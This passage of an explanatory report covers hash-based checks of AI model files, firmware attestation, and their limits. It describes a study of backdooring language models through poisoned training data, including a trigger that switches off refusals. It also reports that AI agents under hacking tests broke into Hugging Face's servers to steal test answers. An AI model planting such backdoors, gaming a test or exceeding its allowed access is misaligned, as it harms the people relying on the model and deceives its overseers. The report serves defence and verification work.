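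Hugging Face was more optimistic in 2024, reporting savings of 30 to 85 per cent for some fine-tuned models and many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. It explained that fine-tuning changes only a subset of the parameters, which fairly describes training with frozen layers. However, the range comes from selected repositories and may not represent the average fine-tuned model. In its worked example, two uploads of the weights file of GPT-2, an early language model, needed 1.2 GB in LFS and 645 MB as chunks. Hugging Face calls this a reduction of 53 per cent, but by its own figures it is about 47 per cent. Part of the saving came from repetition within the first file.

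### Names and digests

People usually request a model file by organisation, repository, version and file name rather than by digest, and the Hub translates the request into a digest. *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub* shows the web address format for such a request, using the image model Qwen-Image-Edit as an example. The version in that address is `main`, which is a *branch*, a label that normally moves to the newest commit each time someone adds one. Git also has *tags*, which developers use to mark releases and usually leave alone, but someone with the necessary rights can delete a tag and recreate it on another commit.

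A program that loads `main` today and again next month may therefore get different weights from the same address. Content addressing does not prevent this, because the new bytes match the new digest and pass every check.

A company can *pin* a model to one version by replacing the branch name in its address with a commit's digest. The repository's owner can still add commits, but cannot put different files under the old digest without finding a collision. Pinning also stops the company from receiving corrections automatically, so someone has to review new versions and update the digest.

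Several records connect a name with the bytes, and different people can alter them:

| Connection | Where the record is | Who can change it | How a user can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or tag to commit | Git repository on the Hub | Anyone with write access, and Hugging Face | By comparing with a commit digest noted earlier |
| Commit to pointer file | Git repository on the Hub | Nobody, without changing the commit's digest | By copying the repository and letting Git recompute its digests |
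| Pointer file to weights | SHA-256 digest in the pointer | Nobody, without changing the pointer | By hashing the weights |
| Xet file hash to chunks | Shards on the storage server | Hugging Face | By recomputing the file hash |

The first row most needs protection. An intruder who steals a developer's password can point a branch to altered weights, and users who request that branch won't see a hash mismatch.

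Pinning a commit gives limited protection against the Hub itself, because most programs request one file at a time instead of copying the Git repository. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows what the standard Python client receives about a file, including the commit's digest, the file's size, a location and, for files in Xet, the data needed to fetch it. The client does not receive the rest of the commit, so it cannot recompute the commit's digest to check that the file belongs to it. A compromised Hub could therefore return a different file along with that file's digest. A user who had recorded the SHA-256 digest of the weights would notice the change, so an inspector should record both the commit and the file digests.

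Some files on the Hub have no commits to pin. In March 2026 Hugging Face introduced Storage Buckets, which it describes as mutable storage for checkpoints, logs and other files that change often and rarely need version control (Hugging Face, 2026). Buckets use Xet, so their contents still have digests, but the data at a given path can change at any time. Checkpoints can be important evidence of how a developer trained a model, and anyone who wants to rely on one in a bucket needs to record its digest when it is made.

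A pinned commit can also disappear while the repository still exists. The Hub lets owners squash a repository's history into a single new commit, which Hugging Face warns is irreversible. The old digest still identifies the old version, but the Hub may no longer be able to return it.

### Deleting shared chunks

Venti avoided the difficulties of deletion by never deleting anything. A public site with petabytes of models can hardly do that, because owners want to remove old versions and storage costs money. Denis's draft defines requests for uploading, finding and rebuilding files, but none for deleting them, so each operator has to design its own method of deletion.

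When an owner deletes a model, the server cannot simply delete its chunks, since other models may need them. In the discussion *Xet Storage Not Deduplicating for Even Simple Binary Files*, a member of the Xet team explains that deduplication covers all repositories at Hugging Face, which makes it hard to show who owns a shared block. Public repositories can share chunks with private ones. *XET* (Denis, 2025), an earlier version of the draft, requires the server to check a user's rights to a file before giving out its download addresses. A query can still reveal that some repository contains a particular chunk, so the draft allows operators to leave very sensitive data out of the shared index.

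*Garbage collection* finds and deletes data that nothing uses any more. One method counts the files that use each chunk and deletes the chunk when its count reaches zero. Another marks every chunk needed by a file that still exists in any version of any repository, then deletes the rest. Both depend on a complete list of the files that use each chunk. Xet also packs chunks together in xorbs. If one chunk in a xorb is still in use, the operator has to keep the whole xorb or copy the chunks still in use into a new one and correct the record of every file that refers to them.

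Deleting unused chunks safely is harder while clients are uploading. A Xet client must upload its xorbs before the shard that refers to them, so for a while the server holds new chunks that no registered file uses. A garbage collector that ran then would delete them. A client may also skip uploading a chunk because its local record shows that the server has it, just as the collector removes the last older file that used it. An operator can reduce these risks by having the collector skip recent data and by checking that every chunk exists before accepting a shard.

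A count that is too low is much worse than one that is too high, because the server deletes data that somebody still needs. A count that is too high only makes the server keep unneeded data. Owners on Hugging Face's forum have complained about storage they could not free, and in *Unable to free up storage* one user suspected that an automatically created branch was keeping old files in storage, though this was unconfirmed.

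Suppose twenty developers fine-tune a 50 GB model with most of its layers frozen, and all twenty versions share 49 GB with the original. Git LFS would store 21 separate copies of that shared data. Deduplicated storage may hold only one, apart from any backups. If the collector wrongly deletes a single 64 KB chunk from the shared part, all 21 models are incomplete, and losing a full xorb removes about a thousand chunks at once. The digests identify the missing chunks but cannot restore them. The loss may go unnoticed until someone tries to download one of the models, because the pointer files and commits still look normal.

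## How firmware is checked against reference values

Anyone can hash a downloaded model with a program independent of the model. Firmware is harder to check because it is stored on a chip inside a device, and inspectors usually read it through the device, which relies on that same firmware to return the data. Altered firmware could return a saved copy of the original image, or just the original digest, and the check would show a match. An inspector could instead open the server and read the chip with separate equipment, but this is slow, takes the server out of service, and shows only what the chip stores, which may differ from what the processor is running.

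Usually, a component that starts before the firmware computes the firmware's digest and stores it where the firmware cannot change it. This digest is called a *measurement*, and the device can later send it to a checker in a signed report.

### Measured boot

In measured boot, each program that runs while a computer starts up measures the next one, by hashing it, before handing over to it. Nothing runs before the first program, so nothing can measure it and the checker has to trust it. This first program is part of the *root of trust*, usually a small piece of hardware with code that nobody can change after manufacture. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023), a specification from the data-centre hardware industry group Open Compute Project (OCP), requires a root of trust in every device that reports on itself. The root of trust measures at least the lowest layer of firmware.

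On a server's main board, the root of trust measures the board firmware. The firmware measures the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and the bootloader measures the kernel, the operating system's core. Each AI accelerator and network card starts separately, with its own firmware and root of trust. In Palmer's specification, a card can pass on messages for a drive connected through it but does not attest to the drive's integrity. A server with eight accelerators and four network cards therefore produces at least thirteen sets of measurements, including the main board's.

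Many servers keep the main board's measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. As Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, point out, a TPM does not collect measurements itself, so another component has to send them to it. The chip has a set of registers that software cannot write to directly. Software can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the register's current value:

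new = H(old ‖ measurement)

The register goes back to its starting value only when the machine restarts. If it starts at 0, and the measurements of the board firmware, bootloader and kernel are m1, m2 and m3, it takes these values:

- r1 = H(0 ‖ m1)
- r2 = H(r1 ‖ m2)
- r3 = H(r2 ‖ m3)

Real digests are too long to follow by eye, so the table below replaces H with a toy rule. The rule triples the old value, adds the measurement, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder.

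| What happens | Measurements in order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 5, 7, 2 | 5 | 22 | 68 |
| The last two stages change places | 5, 2, 7 | 5 | 17 | 58 |
| Someone alters the bootloader | 5, 8, 2 | 5 | 23 | 71 |

The measurements in each of the first two rows add up to 14, so a register that only added them would not detect the change of order. In the third row, the kernel is genuine and has its usual measurement of 2, but the final value is still wrong because it also depends on the bootloader's measurement.

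The toy rule is not secure. The altered bootloader measures the kernel, so it could submit a false value. If it submits 100 instead of 2, the rule gives 3 × 23 + 100 = 169, which leaves a remainder of 68, the normal final value. With SHA-256, finding such a value is infeasible. An altered bootloader can therefore falsify the measurements of everything that starts after it, but it cannot remove its own measurement, which the board firmware submitted before the bootloader ran.

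A wrong final value does not show which stage changed, so the firmware also keeps an event log of the measurements in order. The Trusted Computing Group, which develops the TPM standard, states in its *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) that this log contains hashes of firmware and software, configuration settings and other events critical to starting the machine. The log does not need special protection because the checker can test it against values signed by the TPM. In a talk on TPM attestation, Tricca explains that the checker first verifies the TPM's signature on the register values and then recomputes those values from the log. If the recomputed values match the signed ones, the checker can compare each log entry with its reference value.

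This protection does not cover some log entries. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used open-source code base for board firmware, describes informational entries that do not have to go into a register. One of them identifies the machine's reference manifest. Anyone who can edit the log can change such an entry without affecting the recomputed values, so a checker should use it only as a hint about where to find the manifest.

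### Secure boot

Measured boot records altered code but still lets it run, whereas *secure boot* blocks it. Each stage checks the digital signature on the next stage and refuses to start it unless the signature comes from an accepted key. The device can make this check without a network connection or a reference value for the particular version.

Secure boot alone gives an outsider no evidence that the check took place. It also accepts every version signed with an accepted key, including old ones, unless the device has a separate rule against them. Measured boot identifies the exact version, but someone has to check the result. Palmer requires both, so each device must run only signed firmware and provide signed measurements when the server requests them.

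### From challenge to verdict

Birkholz and colleagues define a common vocabulary for attestation in a document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The *attester* is the device that reports on itself, and the *evidence* is its signed measurements. A *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values from a *reference value provider*, usually the manufacturer. A *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the device. The manufacturer is usually also the *endorser*, which vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably.

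Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a rented accelerator. The hospital is the relying party, and the check could go as follows.

1. The verifier generates an unpredictable number, called a *nonce*, and sends it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator's root of trust signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the device.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks the manufacturer's certificate, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine accelerator.
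4. The verifier obtains the reference values and compares them with the measurements.
5. The verifier signs a verdict and sends it to the hospital, which decides whether to release the records.

A developer could use the same procedure before releasing the key to an encrypted model.

The nonce prevents replay attacks. Without it, someone could record a good report, install altered firmware and send the old report every time a verifier asked. The old report would still have a valid signature, but it could not contain a number the verifier had just chosen.

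The nonce shows only that the device signed the report after receiving the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues note that the device may have made the measurements much earlier, for example when it started. If a server has been running for six months, a fresh report may contain six-month-old firmware measurements, which would not reflect any changes an attacker has since made to the running code in memory. A verifier can require a restart before the check, but this interrupts the server's work.

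A nonce also does not stop an operator from passing the challenge to a different, unaltered device and returning its answer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between the evidence and the device it describes. In the hospital's case, the verifier could require the signed report to include a public key the accelerator has just generated. The hospital would then encrypt the records with that key, so only the device that answered could read them.

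### Where the reference values come from

Most firmware reference values come from the manufacturer, which has the original image. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) specifies what a manifest for these values should contain. A signed base manifest identifies its creator and lists the digests of one or more support manifests, which can hold the expected measurements. System integrators, resellers and owners can also create manifests, which is useful because a server often changes after its main board leaves the factory.

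For a PC, the support manifest can be an event log from the machine itself. NSA's *Firmware Validation for a PC* explains that at the end of production the manufacturer hashes this log, puts the hash in the base manifest and signs it. A verifier can later compare a new log with the original. The reference values are correct for that machine's configuration, but they would also include any alteration made on the production line.

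A newer format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), uses a compact binary encoding and can carry both reference values and the manufacturer's endorsements. Its specification, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), had reached draft 12 but was not yet a finished standard. Manufacturers already use the format. NVIDIA's files follow draft 06, according to its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Draft 07 removed two outer labels from the format, so a worked example on the IETF's wiki has to strip them from an NVIDIA file before displaying it. Anyone who archives these manifests should therefore also record the draft version.

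A manufacturer's manifest identifies genuine firmware but includes no independent assessment of its quality. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), known as S.A.F.E., adds one. An approved outside company reviews the device's design and source code, the manufacturer fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The reviewer then signs a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities with their severity. A data-centre operator can compare this hash with that of the firmware it is about to install.

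*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that firmware does not pass or fail a review, and that nothing is published unless the manufacturer asks for it. A missing report could mean that no review took place or that the manufacturer did not like the result. A manufacturer can also keep a vulnerability out of the report while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days, so a report that lists no vulnerabilities is weaker evidence in its first three months.

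Reviews also have to keep up with releases, because each new version has a new hash. The framework requires a review of every production version, and Kondziela and colleagues say that follow-up reviews concentrate on what has changed since the last one. This makes frequent reviews practical, but a reviewer who looks mainly at new features may miss an old flaw that those features make easier to exploit.

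The remaining way to get a reference value is to compile the firmware from its source code. Anyone who has the code can hash the result and compare it with the hash of the shipped image, without relying on the manufacturer's digest. The hashes will match only if both builds use the same compiler and settings and neither inserts changing data, such as the date. If the image contains the manufacturer's signature, outsiders have to leave it out of the comparison because they cannot reproduce it.

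Rebuilding firmware from source connects the digest to code that people can read, which a vendor manifest does not do. Few outsiders can do this, since manufacturers seldom publish the source. S.A.F.E. reviewers can see the source, and their reports would be stronger evidence if they compiled the shipped image themselves. Otherwise, the manufacturer could show them one version of the code and ship another.

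### NVIDIA's GPU attestation

NVIDIA's GPUs are the most common AI accelerators, and the company publishes reference values for them in signed manifests. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service, it generates a manifest with each build of the driver, the software through which a server uses the GPU, and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA hosts the manifests on its own servers, so an intruder in a customer's data centre cannot replace them.

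Besides the VBIOS image, NVIDIA says the measurements cover the hardware configuration, its state after start-up, some settings that can change while the GPU runs, and microcode, which is low-level code that the driver loads into the GPU. It is less clear how much of the driver they cover, a question that a user raised on NVIDIA's developer forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The mention of microcode suggests that they cover the parts that run on the GPU. The rest of the driver runs on the server's main processor, so a careful verifier should check it through the server's own measurements.

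NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the sequence. A program on the server collects evidence from the GPU, and the verifier fetches the manifests and compares the values. The verifier can be NVIDIA's online service, which returns a signed verdict, or a program that the customer runs locally. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results behind the verdict, including these:

| Result | Possible cause of a failure |
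|---|---|
| The nonce in the report equals the one the GPU received | Someone replayed an old report |
| The report has a valid signature and certificate | The report did not come from a genuine GPU, or its certificate has expired |
| The verifier could fetch both manifests | NVIDIA has no manifest for this version, or its service is unreachable |
| Both manifests have valid signatures | Someone altered a manifest |
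| Each manifest is for the version the GPU reports | The verifier has the wrong manifest |
| The measurements equal the reference values | Someone altered the firmware, or the hardware has changed |

The list also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled. Debugging functions can give an engineer access to a device's internal state, so a relying party with sensitive data should require them to be off.

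The IETF wiki shows the contents of one manifest, for the firmware of NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card. Its five entries are a four-byte configuration version and four 64-byte SHA-512 digests, so all the reference values for that firmware release total 260 bytes.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its signing key and supplies the reference values, and its online service also gives the verdict. A customer who runs the verifier locally takes over only the verdict. Intel describes a combined check of a server and its GPU with two independent verifiers, but Intel's verifies the server and NVIDIA's verifies the GPU, so neither company checks the other's hardware. This arrangement is reasonable for a customer who trusts NVIDIA and wants protection from a cloud company, but a government that suspected NVIDIA itself would learn little from a match.

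### Missing values and multiple versions

A verifier cannot check a measurement without a reference value. Palmer describes servers with parts from many suppliers, and some of those suppliers may publish no manifests. Even a published manifest can be incomplete. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says the company's manifests for network devices include only the measurements that affect security. This avoids false alarms over harmless settings, but it means NVIDIA decides which settings are harmless.

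An owner who lacks a reference value for a device can record its measurements when it is new. Later checks will reveal any change from that state, but not an alteration made before delivery, because the owner would have taken the reference value from the altered firmware.

Most components also have several acceptable versions. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to test whether a measurement equals a single reference value or belongs to a set of them. Suppose a machine has ten components, each with four acceptable versions. If all ten measurements go into one register, it has 4^10, or 1,048,576, acceptable final values, even if the measurements are always recorded in the same order. With an event log, the verifier can check each component separately and needs only 40 reference values.

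Legitimate hardware changes can cause a mismatch too. NVIDIA warns of this for its Hopper GPUs, which can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. The repair changes the measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 reject the new values, so attestation fails on an uncompromised GPU. An operator who has seen several such failures may start to dismiss them and overlook a real attack.

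### Old versions that still match

Genuine firmware can still have known flaws. In a *rollback* attack, the attacker replaces the current firmware with an older version from the same manufacturer and then exploits a known vulnerability in it. Secure boot accepts the old version because its signature is valid. Its measurement also matches the reference value if the manufacturer still publishes the old manifest and the verifier accepts that manifest.

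NVIDIA's version check does not prevent this, since it compares the manifest with the version the GPU reports. If the GPU has an old driver, the verifier uses the old driver's manifest. In April 2025, the IETF wiki's example listing from the service included a manifest for driver 535.104.05, which is from an older series than the 550.90.07 that NVIDIA uses as an example in its list of results. NVIDIA has good reason to keep old manifests available, because customers do not all update at once and a verifier needs the old values to identify older versions still in use.

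A relying party can set a minimum version so that the verifier rejects genuine firmware that is too old. Birkholz and colleagues include this kind of range check among the possible comparisons. Someone has to raise the minimum whenever a serious flaw becomes known. S.A.F.E. reports can help because they link vulnerabilities to firmware hashes, but a report cannot list flaws discovered after it was published.

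Manufacturers can also revoke the certificate behind a manifest, and NVIDIA's verifiers check for revocation. However, one certificate may cover many versions. The certificate in the ConnectX-7 example is for the signer of that product's manifests and is valid until the end of 2039. If NVIDIA revoked it because of one bad version, the good manifests signed with the same key would also become invalid, and NVIDIA would have to sign them again.

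The most direct protection against rollback is in the device. It can store the lowest permitted firmware version in memory where the number can only increase, and refuse to start anything older. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that S.O.L.I.D., a set of OCP security requirements released in January 2026, makes rollback protection mandatory. Manufacturers choose whether to follow these requirements, and many devices in data centres predate them, so an owner should check whether a particular device has this protection. The drawback is that an owner cannot return to the previous version if an update causes problems.

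### A compromised root of trust

These checks depend on the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtains a device's signing key, or controls the part that takes the measurements, can forge evidence. A forged report can contain the correct reference values, which are often public, and the verifier's fresh nonce, so it would pass every check in the table above.

The device's signing key may leak at the factory. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in, so anyone who steals a copy can imitate that device later. Generating the key inside the device avoids this, but the manufacturer still has to certify the right public key. An attacker who gets their own key certified instead can sign forged reports without touching the device. Palmer recommends that manufacturers plan for a hostile factory and assume that its networks are fully compromised.

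The root of trust can also have ordinary programming errors. Caliptra is a root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into their products. The security company NCC Group reviewed it and found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers addressed before the report came out. Vulnerabilities are harder for a manufacturer to address once devices are in use, because part of the root of trust is permanently fixed in the chip.

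Researchers have published successful attacks on several kinds of trusted hardware. The risk is greater when the attacker has physical access to the device, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises more than one that somebody else owns. A company checking its own servers is therefore in a much better position than an inspector checking an AI developer's servers, because the developer has access to them for as long as an attack might take.

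## What a match proves and what it leaves open

An attacker who controls a device's root of trust can obtain a match for altered firmware, because the new digest can equal the reference without coming from the firmware that is running. A match for a model can mislead in similar ways. A match proves only that the bytes hashed now are, beyond practical doubt, the same bytes that someone hashed when making the reference.

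A match almost rules out accidental damage, because a randomly damaged file has only about a 1 in 10^77 chance of matching a 256-bit digest. In practice, a misleading match comes from an attack or from a checker who infers too much from the result. A match is evidence only about the file's bytes, not about who made the file, how many copies exist or who has read them.

The claim also depends on five conditions:

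| Condition | How it fails | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The hash function resists the relevant attack | A dishonest supplier prepares two files with the same digest | A function with no known weakness, such as SHA-256 |
| The reference value is authentic | An intruder replaces it along with the file | A signature, or copies of the value in places the intruder cannot reach |
| The hashing program is honest | An altered program prints the expected digest | A program and a machine under the checker's control, or attestation |
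| The hash covers everything that affects behaviour | Someone changes a file or setting outside the manifest | A complete manifest, with further references for software and settings |
| The bytes checked are the bytes used | Someone changes the data after the check, or the program loads a different copy | Hashing at the point of use, or attested loading |

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. For example, moving from SHA-256 to SHA-512 gives a developer no added protection against an intruder who can overwrite the reference value.

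A checker who can copy the file can easily avoid relying on the owner's hashing program by hashing the copy on a separate machine with a program from an independent source. Testing the owner's program on a sample file is not enough, because an altered program could hash every file correctly except one, for which it prints a stored digest. If the weights are secret, the checker usually has to rely on the owner's machine. Even an unaltered program on that machine hashes only the file the owner selects, so the owner could keep the genuine model on disk for inspections and serve customers a different one.

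A manifest can list every file in the model's directory and still leave out things that affect the model's answers. Spoczynski and Melara point out that current checks cover only the model, not the libraries, drivers and other software it depends on. They also mention low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of new weights without changing the old ones. The original files still match after LoRA, but the model may answer quite differently. An operator can close this gap with a second manifest for the whole deployment, covering the base model, any added weights, the software, the settings and the standing instructions. But every routine software update will then cause a mismatch until someone approves a new reference.

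### Poisoning before the reference

A match cannot reveal anything that was already wrong with the file when someone recorded the reference. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker adds documents to a model's training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. This is usually a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported how few documents this can take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the 13-billion-parameter models received 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100,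 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured the effect by comparing the *perplexity* of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and nonsense scores very high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

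In this experiment, the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed roughly the same across model sizes. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27 per cent of a widely used training dataset, about 1,700 times that share.

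The researchers also planted a more dangerous backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta. The poisoned model refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. On standard tests of ability, the poisoned model did about as well as one fine-tuned on clean data. A developer who ran only such tests before recording the reference hash would probably have missed the backdoor.

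The experiment does not show that an outsider can plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial model. The models trained from scratch were small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Whatever the answers to these questions, hashing cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer recorded their digest. Every faithful copy contains the backdoor and matches the digest. Hashing the training data would not help either if the attacker had put the documents on the web before the developer collected them.

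A match is useful because it lets people apply what they learn about one copy of a model to another. If an institute has tested a model for backdoors, its results apply to every file with the same digest, as long as the user runs the model with similar software and settings. If somebody later finds a backdoor, anyone who has the model can use the digest to tell whether their copy is affected. Testers should therefore hash the exact files they test and include the digest in their report.

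### Between the check and the use

Even when the original is sound, a match gives no protection if the program then uses different bytes from the ones it checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Security researchers recently found several in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running models that generate images, video and audio. According to The Hacker News, Diffusers was downloaded more than 8.1 million times in July 2026.

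Some model repositories contain their own Python code. Diffusers has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is meant to prevent this code from running unless the user agrees. The security firm Zafran found ways around it and published its analysis on 27 July 2026. Users who kept the library up to date were safe by then. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Zafran had reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May.

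The older versions loaded a model in four steps.

1. The library requested the model's configuration file from the Hub.
2. It checked whether this file called for custom code, and stopped if the user had not agreed to that.
3. In a separate request, it downloaded the repository's files.
4. It loaded the model, together with any custom code it now found.

The owner of a repository could change the configuration file between the two requests, so that the library checked a harmless version and loaded a malicious one. In Zafran's tests, the interval lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only if the user had no saved copy of the model. These limits would make it hard to target a particular user. With a popular model, however, an attacker could publish the malicious version briefly and reach some of the people downloading the model at that time.

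Another flaw did not depend on timing. When the user named no custom code, the library turned the missing name into the word "None" and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check in step 2 did not look for this file, so the library would run any code in it. In another variant, the library skipped the check entirely when it loaded a model from a folder on the user's disk.

The faulty check looked for custom code rather than computing a digest, but a hash check split across two requests would fail in the same way. Pinning both requests to one commit should stop an owner from changing the configuration between them, but the owner could still include `None.py` in that commit from the start. If an intruder added that file to a reputable publisher's repository, a user could detect it by comparing the whole download with the publisher's signed manifest.

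Hugging Face fixed the library by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The same principle works for hashing. A program can read the weights into memory once, hash those bytes, and build the model from them without reading the disk again.

### Memory faults after loading

Weights can also change after they have been checked and loaded correctly. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first attack to flip individual bits in the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA GPUs, and reports that these flips could reduce the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 per cent.

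A few flipped bits can do so much damage because of the way computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one bit can change 0.5 to 32,768. A weight that large can overwhelm the other numbers in its layer. The file on disk doesn't change, so its hash will match the reference however often the operator checks it.

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as a defence. It stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this is not enough. With error correction off, they flipped up to 23,500 times as many bits per gigabyte as *GPUHammer* had. Across four GPU models, they found 387 cases of two flipped bits in one group, which error correction would detect but could not repair, and two cases of three, which it could miss. When they switched error correction on in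 one of the GPUs, it had an unrepairable error about once an hour and stopped working each time until someone reset it. Some multiple-bit errors also changed data without warning.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, for instance as another customer of a cloud company that shares GPUs between users. A developer that does not share its hardware is therefore much less exposed. Both papers concern GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which is typical of workstations. The accelerators in large AI data centres mostly use another type of memory, so these error rates do not apply to them.

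An operator can look for such changes by hashing the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that repeats the check every 30 seconds, and they put the speed of GPU memory at 1,000 GB per second or more. At that speed, reading 80 GB of weights takes 0.08 seconds, or about 0.3 per cent of the interval, and the hashing itself takes additional time. The check would find a lasting change within half a minute, but an attacker who could restore the original bits between checks would avoid detection. Spoczynski and Melara also warn against reusing a saved result, because it will still show a match after the weights have changed.

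### Attested loading

An operator can build all these precautions into its own software, but an outsider cannot see whether it has. Attested loading gives the outsider signed evidence from the hardware.

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the rest of the server's software. The processor measures the loading program inside it.
2. The loading program checks the attestation of the GPU and opens an encrypted connection to it.
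3. The program reads the weights, computes their digest, and submits the digest to a register that it cannot reset.
4. It passes the same bytes to the GPU and starts the model.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement of the program, the digest of the weights and the outsider's nonce.

The outsider compares both the program and the weights with reference values. The signed report identifies the program that computed the weights' digest. If the outsider has already read that program's source code and knows that the program runs the same bytes it hashes, the report is also evidence about the model in use. A digest that the owner sends by email doesn't show which program computed it or what happened to the weights afterwards. The outsider never needs to see the weights, so a developer can keep them secret.

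Spoczynski and Melara propose that the GPU compute the digest itself. The weights then don't have to be transferred after they are checked and before they are used, which is when a malicious device on the server's internal connections might alter them. But the signed report still has to wait for Intel's TDX Connect.

Even a complete system would not solve some of the earlier problems. A memory fault can alter the weights on the GPU after the processor has signed its report. The report also covers only one virtual machine, and the owner may run hundreds of others with a different model. Users such as the hospital that rented an accelerator can protect themselves from being sent to one of those by encrypting their requests with a key from the report. As with firmware attestation, the outsider has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, but no longer has to trust the owner of the server.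 That is a clear improvement when the owner is the one being inspected, unless the owner can physically tamper with the hardware.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers. Many companies download models from the Hugging Face Hub, so they needed to know whether anyone had altered those models.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still investigating. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications on the Hub), and described its software packages and container images as "verified clean". The second claim is more definite, because "no evidence" could follow from either an exhaustive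 comparison of files or a search of incomplete logs. The disclosure does not explain how the company checked either group.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to cheat on their test by stealing the answers. They had opened five customer datasets that seemed connected to the test. The company now said that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

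*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives further details from the same account. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days from 11 July and obtained write permissions. The company found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. Dubach does not say whether the write permissions extended to customers' models, and warns that finding no changed packages does not show that the agents could not have changed them.

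Hugging Face's statement about the models is plausible, since altering a model would not have helped the agents find test answers. Still, an outsider who accepts it is relying on the company's investigation of its own systems. Comparing the models with digests from another source offers a check that does not depend on that investigation.

Suppose a hospital recorded the SHA-256 digests of a model's files on 1 July and kept them on its own computers. If it downloaded the same version on 20 July and the digests matched, it would know that the new copy was unchanged, whatever had happened at Hugging Face. It could also check a copy it had downloaded on 12 July, during the breach. Many users already had suitable references, because a Git copy of a repository from before 11 July includes the pointer file for each large file. A digest first looked up on the Hub on 20 July would be much weaker evidence,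 because an intruder who could replace a model might also have replaced its pointer.

An auditor with enough old references could have tested the company's statement on more models. If 3,000 models chosen at random had all matched, the auditor could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one model in a thousand had changed. But an attacker would be more likely to alter one popular model than thousands of obscure ones, so it would make sense to check the most downloaded models first and then sample the rest at random.

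Independent digests could not have helped with a model whose digest nobody outside the company had recorded before the breach, because there was nothing to compare. An intruder might also have replaced a model for an hour and then restored it. Every later download would match, and only someone who had kept a copy from that hour could discover the substitution. A digest also cannot show whether an intruder has read or copied a file, because neither changes the file. The known harm in this case was unauthorised access to data and credentials, which a digest check would not detect.

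### How to read a mismatch

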